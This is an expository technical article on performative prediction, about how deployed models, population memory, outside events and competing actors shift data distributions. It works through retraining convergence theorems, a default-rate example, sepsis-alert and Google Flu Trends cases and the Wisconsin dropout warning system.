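# Distribution shift that depends on more than the deployed model: history, outside change and other actors

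## The assumption that the deployed model alone determines the data

In machine learning theory, performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change what they predict. In ordinary supervised learning, a modeller fits a model to past data and expects future data to look similar. That expectation fails once people act on the predictions. If a bank rates an applicant as likely to default, it will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some applicants will also close credit lines when they learn that open ones count against them. In both cases, the bank's next batch of data comes from a population that its scoring rule has altered.

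The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people would act on any forecast that carried authority. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose that publishing the forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), and that both numbers lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph meets the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea to machine learning. There, a model applied to many people at once replaces the single forecast, and the modeller needs a way to find the meeting point as well as a proof that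 one exists.

### The framework

Their central device is the distribution map. Let θ stand for the parameters of the deployed model, for instance the weights in the bank's scoring formula. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data, features and outcomes together, that results from deploying θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, and the performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

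PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ).

The difficulty is that θ occurs twice. A change of model changes the predictions, and it also changes the population.

This gives two ways to define a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model θ is the best fit to the data it produces, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). A bank with a stable scoring rule can refit on its newest data every month and get the same rule back. The bank can easily check stability by collecting current data, refitting and comparing the two rules. Optimality is much harder to check, because the bank generally cannot tell from data collected under one rule how applicants would behave under another.

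Most organisations deal with shifting data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised form of this process "repeated risk minimization". The modeller deploys θ_t, observes D(θ_t), chooses the θ_{t+1} that best fits that distribution, and repeats. The stable models are exactly those that this procedure leaves unchanged.

Whether it ever gets there depends on how violently the population reacts, and measuring that takes a distance between distributions. The theory uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth; the distance is the least work, in mass times distance carried, that turns one pile into the other. If one applicant in ten raises her credit score by 20 points and the rest stay put, the distribution of scores has moved by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if

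W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models,

so ε is the most that the data can move per unit change of the model. With ε = 0 the data ignore the model and ordinary supervised learning returns.

### Why retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues also puts two conditions on the loss. It must be β-smooth, which for this purpose means that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit. And it must be γ-strongly convex: as a function of θ it curves upward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. If both hold, D is ε-sensitive and

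εβ/γ < 1,

then repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model, and every round multiplies the remaining distance by εβ/γ or less.

The proof starts with two models, θ and φ, that the bank might have in use, and the models G(θ) and G(φ) that it would get by refitting after each. By sensitivity, the Wasserstein distance between the two data distributions is at most ε‖θ − φ‖. By smoothness, the gradients of any candidate model's expected loss on the two distributions differ by at most β times that distance. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) state this step as a separate lemma in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*. The two gradients therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.

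Let the candidate be G(φ). It is the best fit to D(φ), so its gradient on D(φ) is zero, and its gradient on D(θ) can be no larger than εβ‖θ − φ‖. (If the best fit sits on the edge of the permitted parameters the gradient need not vanish, but the conditions for a minimum lead to the same inequality.) Strong convexity supplies the other half. On D(θ), any model at distance r from the best fit G(θ) has a gradient of size at least γr. Since G(φ) has a small gradient there, it must lie close to G(θ):

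γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so it is a contraction when εβ/γ is below one. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, refitting then has exactly one fixed point, and repeated refitting converges to it from any starting model. In engineering terms, εβ/γ is the gain of a feedback loop, because the data move by at most ε for each unit the model moves, and the best fit moves by at most β/γ for each unit the data move.

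The same paper gives a one-dimensional example. Let θ be the default rate, in per cent, that a bank predicts for a class of borrowers and builds into their interest rate. One per cent would default even if the bank predicted zero, and each predicted point adds ε points by making the loans more expensive, so the outcome is y = 1 + εθ. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², for which β = γ = 2, so the condition reduces to ε < 1. The best fit predicts the observed rate, so retraining gives θ_{t+1} = 1 + εθ_t.

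With ε = 0.6 and a first model that predicts 0, the retrained models predict 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.176 and so on, approaching 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Each round multiplies the gap to 2.5 by 0.6, so it is below 0.01 after eleven rounds. With ε = 1, the sequence is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. With ε = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, which makes no sense as a default rate but is a valid fixed point. Retraining from 0 then moves away from it: 1, 2.5, 4.75.

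Perdomo and colleagues use counterexamples to show that each of the theorem's conditions is needed. Without strong convexity, for example, a loss of βyθ on the interval from −1 to 1, with outcome εθ, makes retraining alternate between 1 and −1 however small ε is. If a small change in the model can change the population abruptly, a stable model may not exist. Suppose the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is below ½. Under squared loss, retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no model is stable.

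Such jumps are common in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the requirement of weak and smooth influence patently false in practice, because doctors and schools commonly act when a score crosses a cutoff, which changes a person's treatment abruptly. The effect on the whole population presumably depends on how the scores are distributed. A small change of model moves only a few people across the cutoff if scores are spread out smoothly, but it can move a large group at once if they all share a score. When effects are strong but continuous, stable models still exist on a bounded parameter set, but Farina and Perdomo report a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding one is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. This means it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems for which nobody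 knows an efficient general method.

Retraining can still converge in a given case when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from 18,357 real loan records, in which applicants could adjust three of ten features, including the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining a logistic regression settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. The team also tried a procedure that needs less computation, taking a single gradient step between deployments. It also converged for small ε, although every value they tested was above the cutoff in their theorem for that procedure. Staying below a cutoff therefore guarantees convergence, but the cutoff can be stricter than necessary. However, the applicants reacted according to a formula that the researchers wrote, which is typical of the field.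 Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a range of models in the real world.

### Stable and optimal models differ

In the default-rate example the stable model is also optimal, since it predicts perfectly and its loss is zero, but a stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin actually lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the loss is again squared error. Here μ is the coin's bias before any effect of the prediction, and ε is how strongly the prediction changes that bias.

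The performative risk has two parts. The coin has a variance of its own, ¼ − (μ + εθ)², which no prediction can remove, and the prediction misses the true probability by an amount whose square is (μ − (1 − ε)θ)². Together they make

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). A stable model has to predict the true probability, so that the second part vanishes, and this gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). For μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 the numbers come out as follows, with the probabilities for X = +1.

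| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback (θ = μ) | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.170 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated. A forecaster who uses it announces a 90% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The exaggeration still reduces the total error because it pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The variance falls from 0.179 to 0.16, while the miscalibration adds a squared error of only 0.01.

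Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low risk steering. They contrast it with learning, which means fitting the data as they currently are. The coin example shows why a forecaster who only learns will not find the optimum, θ = 0.4. On the data that the stable model produces, θ = 0.4 has a risk of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the stable model itself. Its risk is lower only on the data it produces once deployed. If somebody deploys it and then goes back to routine retraining, θ falls to 0.3, 0.275 and 0.269, approaching the stable value of 0.267 again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

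How much a modeller loses by settling for stability depends on ε. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit change of the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This bound keeps the two close when ε is small, but it can be too loose to be useful when ε is larger. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. This happens in their construction once ε exceeds γ/(2β), which is still within the range where retraining is guaranteed to converge, so a bank could retrain until its rule stopped changing and end up with the worst rule available.

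### What the notation D(θ) claims

Everything so far assumes that the data distribution is a function of θ alone. Under this assumption, the same model always produces the same data, regardless of the date, which models were deployed before it, or what anyone else is doing. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly state that deploying one model at two different times must lead to the same distribution, and they note that the older literature on concept drift is more general because it allows data to change for any reason.

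In their simulator, applicants start every round from the features in the original loan records and adjust those to the current scoring rule. Someone who closed two credit lines because of last year's rule therefore has them open again when the new rule takes effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as the environment reacting to each model "as if it were the first model deployed".

A less restrictive law of motion would be

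d_t = F(d_{t−1}, θ_t, w_t).

Here d_t is the distribution the bank faces in round t. It depends on the deployed model θ_t and on the previous distribution d_{t−1}, since applicants carry their debts, habits and credit histories from one round to the next. It also depends on w_t, which stands for everything outside the bank's control, such as a recession, a new consumer-credit law or a rival bank's scoring rule. The distribution map is the special case in which only the deployed model matters, so F(d, θ, w) = D(θ) for every d and w.

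Researchers have since made the data distribution depend on more than the deployed model, mostly by adding one argument at a time. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds the previous distribution, d_{t−1}, through a transition map, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) lets the distribution map itself vary over time.

The simple version is compatible with accepting that recessions and memories exist. Dropping w_t can mean assuming that outside conditions stay constant during the analysis. In the default-rate example, the number 1 represents those conditions, as the percentage of borrowers who would default anyway. If a recession raises it to 2, the default rate becomes 3.5%, and the unchanged model's prediction of 2.5%, which was exactly right before, is now too low.

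Dropping d_{t−1} can be justified in a similar way. Although the population may well be affected by its past, D(θ) can stand for the distribution it settles into, provided that the bank waits long enough after each deployment and the population always settles into the same distribution under a given model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the formalism doesn't specify how long to wait. Drivers who follow a navigation system might reach a new equilibrium within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to work out how a new scoring rule treats them. A bank that retrains every quarter would then be fitting its models to a population that is still changing. Whether D(θ) is a fair description therefore depends on how often the modeller redeploys as well as on the population.

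### What the simplification buys

The most obvious benefit of the assumption is a fixed target. As Lee and Zrnic observe, if D does not change with time, neither do the stable model and the optimal model. It then makes sense to ask whether retraining converges to one of them. Under the general law, which model is best depends on the date, the starting population and the state of the outside world. Perdomo and colleagues made the assumption partly for this reason. Work on concept drift had struggled to agree on a common language and objective, and letting the deployed model determine the distribution avoided that difficulty. The assumption also keeps old data useful, because what the bank observed under a scoring rule three years ago is as informative as new data about what that rule would produce today.

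The assumption's other benefit is that nobody has to plan ahead. Under D(θ), this month's scoring rule has no effect on what next month's rule will produce, so a bad experiment affects only one month. The bank can try a harsh rule, look at the result and go back. In the general law, θ_t shapes d_t, and the next round starts from d_t. A rule that looks good this month may leave a population that is harder to serve for years, so to choose well the bank has to weigh that in advance.

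This distinction separates bandit problems from Markov decision processes. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and its choices do not affect later options. In a Markov decision process, each choice also changes the state from which the next one starts. Kehrenberg and colleagues place the basic form of performative prediction closer to the bandit problem. The learner has more information than a gambler at slot machines, who sees only the reward from the lever she pulled. A bank that has deployed a rule sees the applicants' features and, in time, their repayments, so it can calculate the loss of any other rule on those same people. It cannot see how they would have changed under the other rule, but ε-sensitivity limits how large that change can be.

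## The causes of shift that the assumption leaves out

A bank that kept one scoring rule for ten years would still see its applicants change. Some would keep adjusting to the rule long after its launch, and others would lose their jobs, move to a competitor or grow old. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that data change "for many different reasons". The causes that D(θ) omits range from the bank's own past decisions to events no bank can influence.

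### What else moves the data

In a recommendation system, what a viewer watches today depends on both today's recommendations and the tastes she formed while following recommendations from earlier models. A platform that reinstates its model from two years ago therefore won't see the same viewing behavior it saw then. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) accounts for this by letting the data depend on the entire history of deployed models.

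People may also respond to an old model because they haven't heard of the new one. Brown and colleagues describe a population of equal groups in which the first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. If a bank's applicants form three such groups and the bank changes its scoring rule every quarter, only a third of them have adapted to the current rule. If the bank then keeps that rule, the last group adapts two quarters later. Until then, the bank judges that group by criteria the group does not yet know, which Brown and colleagues treat as a disadvantage in itself.

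Seasons and the economy change the data independently of the learner. Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity in the United States from web searches. Its engineers looked for search terms whose popularity matched past flu figures, and they had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which matched only because basketball and flu both peak in winter. Other terms with the same weakness evidently remained, and the system completely missed the H1N1 pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season in 2009.

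A new law can change which factors matter. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which demand for a product depends on its price until a new tax policy starts to affect demand as well. A change in how data is measured can have a similar effect on the data even if people's circumstances stay the same. This probably happened to Google Flu Trends after 2011, when Google redesigned parts of its search engine.

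Other organisations' models can also cause shift. Morgenstern noted in 1928 that a monopoly forecast affects events more strongly than one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service with millions of users. If a competitor enters the market, the first service's predictions reach fewer drivers and affect traffic less. The competitor thus changes both the traffic and its sensitivity ε to the first service's model.

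Finally, the learner may start to observe different people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, note that lenders who use a predictive model may end up with data on approved loans only. They also describe loops in which a group supplies less and less of the training data and in extreme cases disappears from it. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a related process, in which each user group keeps its own fixed distribution but its share of the population depends on how accurate the predictor is for that group. For example, a voice assistant that misunderstands one dialect may lose the people who speak it, and then has less data to learn the dialect from. D(θ) could describe the group shares if they depended only on the current model, but it fails when users who left last year stay away after the model improves.

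### Two ways to divide the causes

Fybish and Susnjak classify shifts by whether the deployed model causes them. An exogenous shift comes from outside and is largely independent of the model, while an endogenous shift results from decisions based on the model. D(θ) omits all exogenous shift and also the delayed part of endogenous shift. For example, applicants who still follow an old scoring rule are part of an endogenous shift, because the bank caused their behaviour, but D(θ) cannot express that behaviour because it is a function of the current rule only.

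Barboza and colleagues use the same two words differently. They start from a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its direct causes and some noise:

X_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i).

Here pa_i stands for the variables that directly cause X_i, and U_i for influences from outside the model. Exogenous drift changes the inputs, which are the variables at the top of the causal graph, while every function f_i stays the same. Endogenous drift changes one of the functions, and is called target drift if that function produces the outcome to be predicted. Structural drift adds or removes a cause, as the tax policy does, and confounder drift changes a variable that influences both a feature and the outcome.

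Fybish and Susnjak ask who caused a change, and Barboza and colleagues ask where in the data-generating process it happened. Any combination of answers is possible. Three of the medical examples below come from Fybish and Susnjak, and the one about drug resistance comes from Barboza and colleagues.

| | An input changes ("exogenous drift") | A mechanism changes ("endogenous drift") |
|---|---|---|
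| The model did not cause it ("exogenous shift") | The population ages | Patients become resistant to a drug |
| The model caused it ("endogenous shift") | A triage system changes which patients arrive | A readmission warning leads to follow-up care that prevents the readmission |

The two schemes give opposite labels to the top-right and bottom-left cases. Both are useful, but for different decisions. A hospital that wants to know whether another model would have avoided the shift needs to know who caused it. Knowing what changed is more useful for judging whether the old model still predicts well. In experiments on synthetic data, Barboza and colleagues introduced a drift event every 2,000 samples and tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning from new data. Changes in the inputs left accuracy mostly stable on two of three causal graphs and affected it on the third. When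 a mechanism changed, accuracy dropped, then recovered once the tree had seen enough new cases.

Confounder drift is especially easy to misread. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors mostly reserve for severe cases. Suppose, for illustration, that the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Suppose also that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If half of all patients are severe cases, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients. If the share of severe cases falls to a tenth, the figures become 78% and 79%. An analyst without data on severity would conclude that a harmful treatment had become almost harmless, although its benefit stayed at ten percentage points for both mild and severe cases.

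Some shifts also don't divide neatly into an outside part and a part that the model caused. In the default-rate example with ε = 0.6, the recession raises the baseline from 1% to 2%, and the default rate rises from 2.5% to 5% once retraining has settled. One percentage point of that increase would have occurred under any model. The other 1.5 points required both the recession and the bank's response to it, so anyone attributing the shift has to decide how to count them.

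### Hospitals and flu searches

The first months of COVID-19 show how much the data can change while a model stays in place. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They collected its scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, applied the same alert threshold throughout, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

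For eight weeks before that date, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day stayed at 9 or 10%, so any influence the model had on the wards was apparently steady. The daily share rose from 9% (953 of 10,159 patients) three weeks before the first case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to the cancellation of elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away, and to sicker patients among those who remained. By a rough calculation from their figures, the absence of 3,525 patients would have raised the share only to 14%, even if none of them would have triggered an alert. The rest of the increase must come from how sick the remaining patients were. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra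 alerts may have been correct.

Outcomes also changed quickly. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) examined 431,017 hospital stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Mortality from COVID-19-associated sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis was stable at 14.5%. By the end, a model that had learned the early COVID-19 death rate would have predicted more than twice the actual rate, but a similar model for bacterial sepsis would have needed no correction.

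Google Flu Trends is a more ambiguous case. Google updated the system after its failure in 2009, but between August 2011 and September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. By early 2013 it was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated. A simple projection from the CDC's own figures, which arrive about two weeks late, had an average error about a third smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two sources cut the error of Google Flu Trends by more than half, so the searches were still informative.

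Two years of overestimates are more likely to have come from changes to the search engine than from alarming news coverage, which may explain a single bad season. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Both features could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the system's errors. Some of the earlier problems came from how the system was built rather than from a shift in the data. The original version selected its search terms from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some of the terms probably matched by chance.

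The episode also shows that whether a change counts as "outside" depends on the learner. Google caused the change in searches, but the change would have happened whichever flu model the company had deployed, so it was exogenous to the flu model.

These figures show that outside causes can outweigh whatever effect a deployed model has, in as little as three weeks. They don't measure how common such disruptions are, because a pandemic is an extreme event and researchers study systems that have visibly failed.

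### The Wisconsin dropout system

The effect of the predictions themselves is harder to measure. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school student's probability of graduating from high school on time and sorted students into low, moderate and high risk. If the system worked as intended, a high-risk label would be self-negating, because the school would step in and the student would graduate on time.

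Perdomo, Britton and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023; conference version 2025). The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each predicted probability and labeled students high-risk if their adjusted score was below 0.785. Students just on either side of that cutoff are nearly alike apart from the label, so the difference in their graduation rates estimates the label's effect on graduation. The team compared students within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

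| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 0.17 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 0.38 | 2,746 |

Both point estimates show a jump at the cutoff, but both confidence intervals include zero, and Perdomo, Britton and colleagues write that they cannot rule out that the labels had no effect. At a 75% confidence level, the interval for the high-risk label excludes zero (0.8 to about 8.8 points), which is weak evidence of a benefit.

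An effect of 4.8 percentage points would matter a great deal to the students concerned. It is about the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in the state and one at the 85th. But the system labelled about 11% of students as high risk, so even if all of them gained 4.8 points, and not just those near the cutoff, the statewide graduation rate would rise by only about half a point.

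A likely reason for a weak effect is that a risk score changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. About two thirds of districts used the system regularly, and the department recommended looking at high-risk students first. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools got no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Schools may also have had little room to help because of their circumstances. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues found that features of schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as the full set of individual data, and that five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. These lasting differences between places show that forces other than the predictions drive graduation, but not that those forces shifted over time.

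The study also does not show how sensitive graduation is to the choice of model. It estimates the effect of a label near one cutoff, whereas ε describes how much the whole distribution would shift if the department deployed a different model. A weak label effect would suggest a small ε, at least for models that differ only in whom they label.

### When the simplification is fair

Although outside causes can be strong and the effect of predictions hard to detect, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that the simplicity of the D(θ) formalism "is its virtue", since it isolates one mechanism, the effect of deployment on the data. This mechanism is also worth isolating because feedback can make retraining itself diverge, as in the default-rate example with ε = 1.5, whereas one refit on the new data is enough after a single outside event.

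The simple theory can describe how a bank recovers from an outside shock, as long as conditions stay steady afterwards. After the recession in the default-rate example, retraining moves the prediction from 2.5% to 3.5%, 4.1%, 4.46% and on towards 5%. This is ordinary convergence under a new distribution map. The bank needs seven rounds of retraining to come within 0.1 points of the new stable value, which takes 21 months if it retrains quarterly. If the recession ends within a year, the bank will not get that close.

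Whether D(θ) is a fair approximation thus depends on how three time scales compare: the time between retrainings, the time the population takes to adjust, and the time outside conditions take to change noticeably. The approximation is good if people adjust long before the next retraining and outside conditions stay about the same over many retrainings. A navigation company that retrains every month probably meets both requirements for most of the year, since drivers adjust quickly and the road network changes slowly.

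Slow adjustment violates the first requirement. Suppose a bank retrains quarterly, and each month one fifth of the applicants who have not yet adapted to a new scoring rule adapt to it. When the bank retrains, 51% still behave as they did before the new rule. After a year, only 7% would. Waiting a year would therefore make D(θ) a decent description, but would also leave an outdated rule in place for longer.

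If the learner retrains much faster than people adjust, people have reason to anticipate its updates instead of responding to the current model. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours while spammers revise their emails once a week. A spammer gains little by tailoring a message to the current filter, which will soon be replaced, and does better by anticipating how the filter will respond to the message. This reverses the usual order, because the population moves first and the model reacts to the data. The paper also mentions ride-share drivers who logged off together to trigger higher fares and then returned to collect them. A distribution map cannot represent this behaviour, because the drivers were responding to how the platform updates its prices and not to the current prices.

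Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a learner that updates slowly ends up at the equilibrium in which it leads, and one that updates quickly ends up at the equilibrium in which the population leads. In a logistic regression model where people can change their features but not their true labels, both the learner and the population prefer the second equilibrium. A platform might therefore have good reason to retrain so quickly that D(θ) is the wrong description of the shift.

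Outside change breaks the approximation when it is fast relative to retraining. The share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled in about three weeks, which would have been too fast for any model retrained annually or quarterly. Slower drift is less of a problem. Lee and Zrnic show that retraining can stay close to a moving stable model if outside conditions change gradually and the feedback is not too strong.

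The requirements can also conflict, since a slow population is a reason to retrain less often and a fast-changing environment is a reason to retrain more often. If applicants need three years to adjust to a rule and the economy changes every two, the bank cannot observe D(θ) on any retraining schedule, because conditions will always change before the population has finished adjusting.

The retraining interval can be misleading if outcomes take a long time to arrive. Wisconsin trained new models every year, but it had to wait until the end of high school to learn whether students had graduated. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. On that schedule, students who received scores in 2013–14 could not enter the training data until 2018–19, so any effect of the early scores took five years to reach a new model. Outside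 changes took just as long. The model that scored eighth-graders in the first full school year of the pandemic was trained on students who had spent almost all of their school years before it.

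## Populations that remember earlier models

Brown and colleagues bring memory into performative prediction by giving the population a state, which is its current distribution. In round t the bank publishes a model θ_t, and the population moves from its previous distribution to

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

The bank then observes d_t and incurs the expected loss of θ_t on it. The bank does not know the transition map Tr, which is deterministic and the same in every round. If Tr does not depend on the previous distribution, it reduces to the distribution map D(θ).

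### The default-rate example with memory

In the default-rate example, 1% of borrowers would default anyway and each predicted point adds ε points through higher interest rates. Suppose now that defaults also lead to further defaults, perhaps because people who are owed money fall behind on their own loans. If d is last quarter's default rate in per cent, this quarter's rate is

1 + εd + εθ.

Brown and colleagues use this formula, with predictions of at least 1, to show that memory can make retraining fail. Under squared loss, the best fit still predicts the last observed rate, so the new θ equals d. The next default rate is 1 + 2εd, so each retraining changes the prediction from θ to 1 + 2εθ, compared with 1 + εθ without memory.

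| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.4 | 1, 1.4, 1.56, 1.62, … settles at 1.67 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, … settles at 5 |
| ε = 0.6 | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18, … settles at 2.5 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, … diverges |

With ε = 0.4, memory triples the default rate at which retraining settles, to 5 points. One point is the baseline, two come from last quarter's defaults and two from the interest rates. With memory, the prediction also takes 27 rounds to come within 0.01 of its final value, compared with 5 without it.

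With ε = 0.6 the predictions grow without limit. They would pass 100% after 16 retrainings, so the linear formula must break down before then, but by then the bank would have been raising its rates for four years. The population is stable without retraining. If the bank kept predicting 1%, the default rate would rise from 1% to 2.2%, 2.92% and 3.35%, and level off at 4%. Memory and retraining each multiply a disturbance by 0.6 per quarter when acting alone, and by 1.2 when acting together.

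### Stable pairs and the stricter condition

With memory, a model can no longer be stable by itself, because the same model can meet different populations. Brown and colleagues therefore define a stable pair, consisting of a distribution d_S and a model θ_S, by two requirements:

d_S = Tr(d_S; θ_S), and θ_S is the best fit to d_S.

In other words, the population no longer changes while the model is in use, and the bank has no reason to change the model. Each requirement can hold without the other. With ε = 0.4, if a bank sees a default rate of 1% and predicts 1%, its prediction fits perfectly, but next quarter's rate will be 1.8%. If it keeps predicting 1% for years, the default rate settles at 2.33%, and the prediction is then 1.33 percentage points too low. Both requirements hold only when the default rate and the prediction are both 5%.

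To guarantee that retraining finds a stable pair, Brown and colleagues limit how strongly the population can depend on its past as well as on the model. A transition map is ε-jointly sensitive if

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

for all pairs of distributions and models. Their main theorem says that, if the loss is also β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

then repeated retraining converges to a unique stable pair from any starting point. Every round multiplies the remaining distance by at most ε(1 + β/γ).

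The proof needs only one step beyond the argument for the memoryless case. Take two populations whose distributions lie a distance r apart, and let the bank retrain on each. As before, the two best fits differ by at most (β/γ)r. Now let both populations react. They differ in their past by r, which contributes at most εr to their new distance, and they face models that differ by (β/γ)r, which contributes at most ε(β/γ)r. The new distance is therefore at most ε(1 + β/γ)r. If that factor is below one, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's theorem supplies the unique fixed point. (Brown and colleagues run the argument on pairs of a distribution and a model and arrive at the same factor.)

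Without memory, the condition was εβ/γ < 1. Memory adds ε to the left side, to account for the part of a disturbance that persists because the population remembers it. Brown and colleagues also require β to limit how fast the gradient changes with θ, so β is at least γ. Their theorem therefore applies only when ε is below one half, however well-behaved the loss is.

The default-rate example shows that no weaker condition guarantees convergence in general. There β = γ = 2, so the theorem requires ε < ½, and the predictions converge when ε < ½ and diverge when ε ≥ ½. The same is true for other values of β/γ. With the loss (γ/2)θ² − βyθ, the best fit to an outcome y is (β/γ)y, so the default rate goes from d to 1 + ε(1 + β/γ)d and diverges whenever the condition fails.

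For a particular population, though, the condition can be much too strict. One reason is that a single ε has to cover both memory and the reaction to the model, so it must be at least as large as the stronger of the two. If a bank knew that memory had strength a and the reaction had strength b, the argument above would give the condition a + bβ/γ < 1. For example, a default rate of 1 + 0.1d + 0.6θ has a joint sensitivity of 0.6, which is too large for the theorem to apply, yet retraining takes θ to 1 + 0.7θ and settles at 3.33.

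### The long-run distribution

The best model is also harder to define than before, because the loss in any round depends on the population the bank started with. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by considering what happens if the bank deploys one model forever. When ε is below 1, each round under a fixed model brings any two populations closer together, so the population approaches a single long-run distribution d_θ that depends on θ but not on the starting population. When ε = 1, the population may not converge. For example, a default rate d that becomes 6 − d each round can alternate between 2 and 4 forever under a fixed model.

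The long-run loss of a model is its expected loss on d_θ, and the optimal model is the one with the lowest long-run loss. In the default-rate example,

d_θ = (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.4, the optimal prediction is 5%, which is also the stable one, and its long-run loss is zero. For ε = 0.6, there is an optimal prediction but no stable one. Raising the prediction by one percentage point raises the long-run default rate by 1.5 points, so the gap between them widens as the prediction rises. The bank therefore does best with the lowest permitted prediction, 1%, even though 4% of borrowers then default. It would have to stop retraining to keep that prediction, because the next refit would replace it with a worse one.

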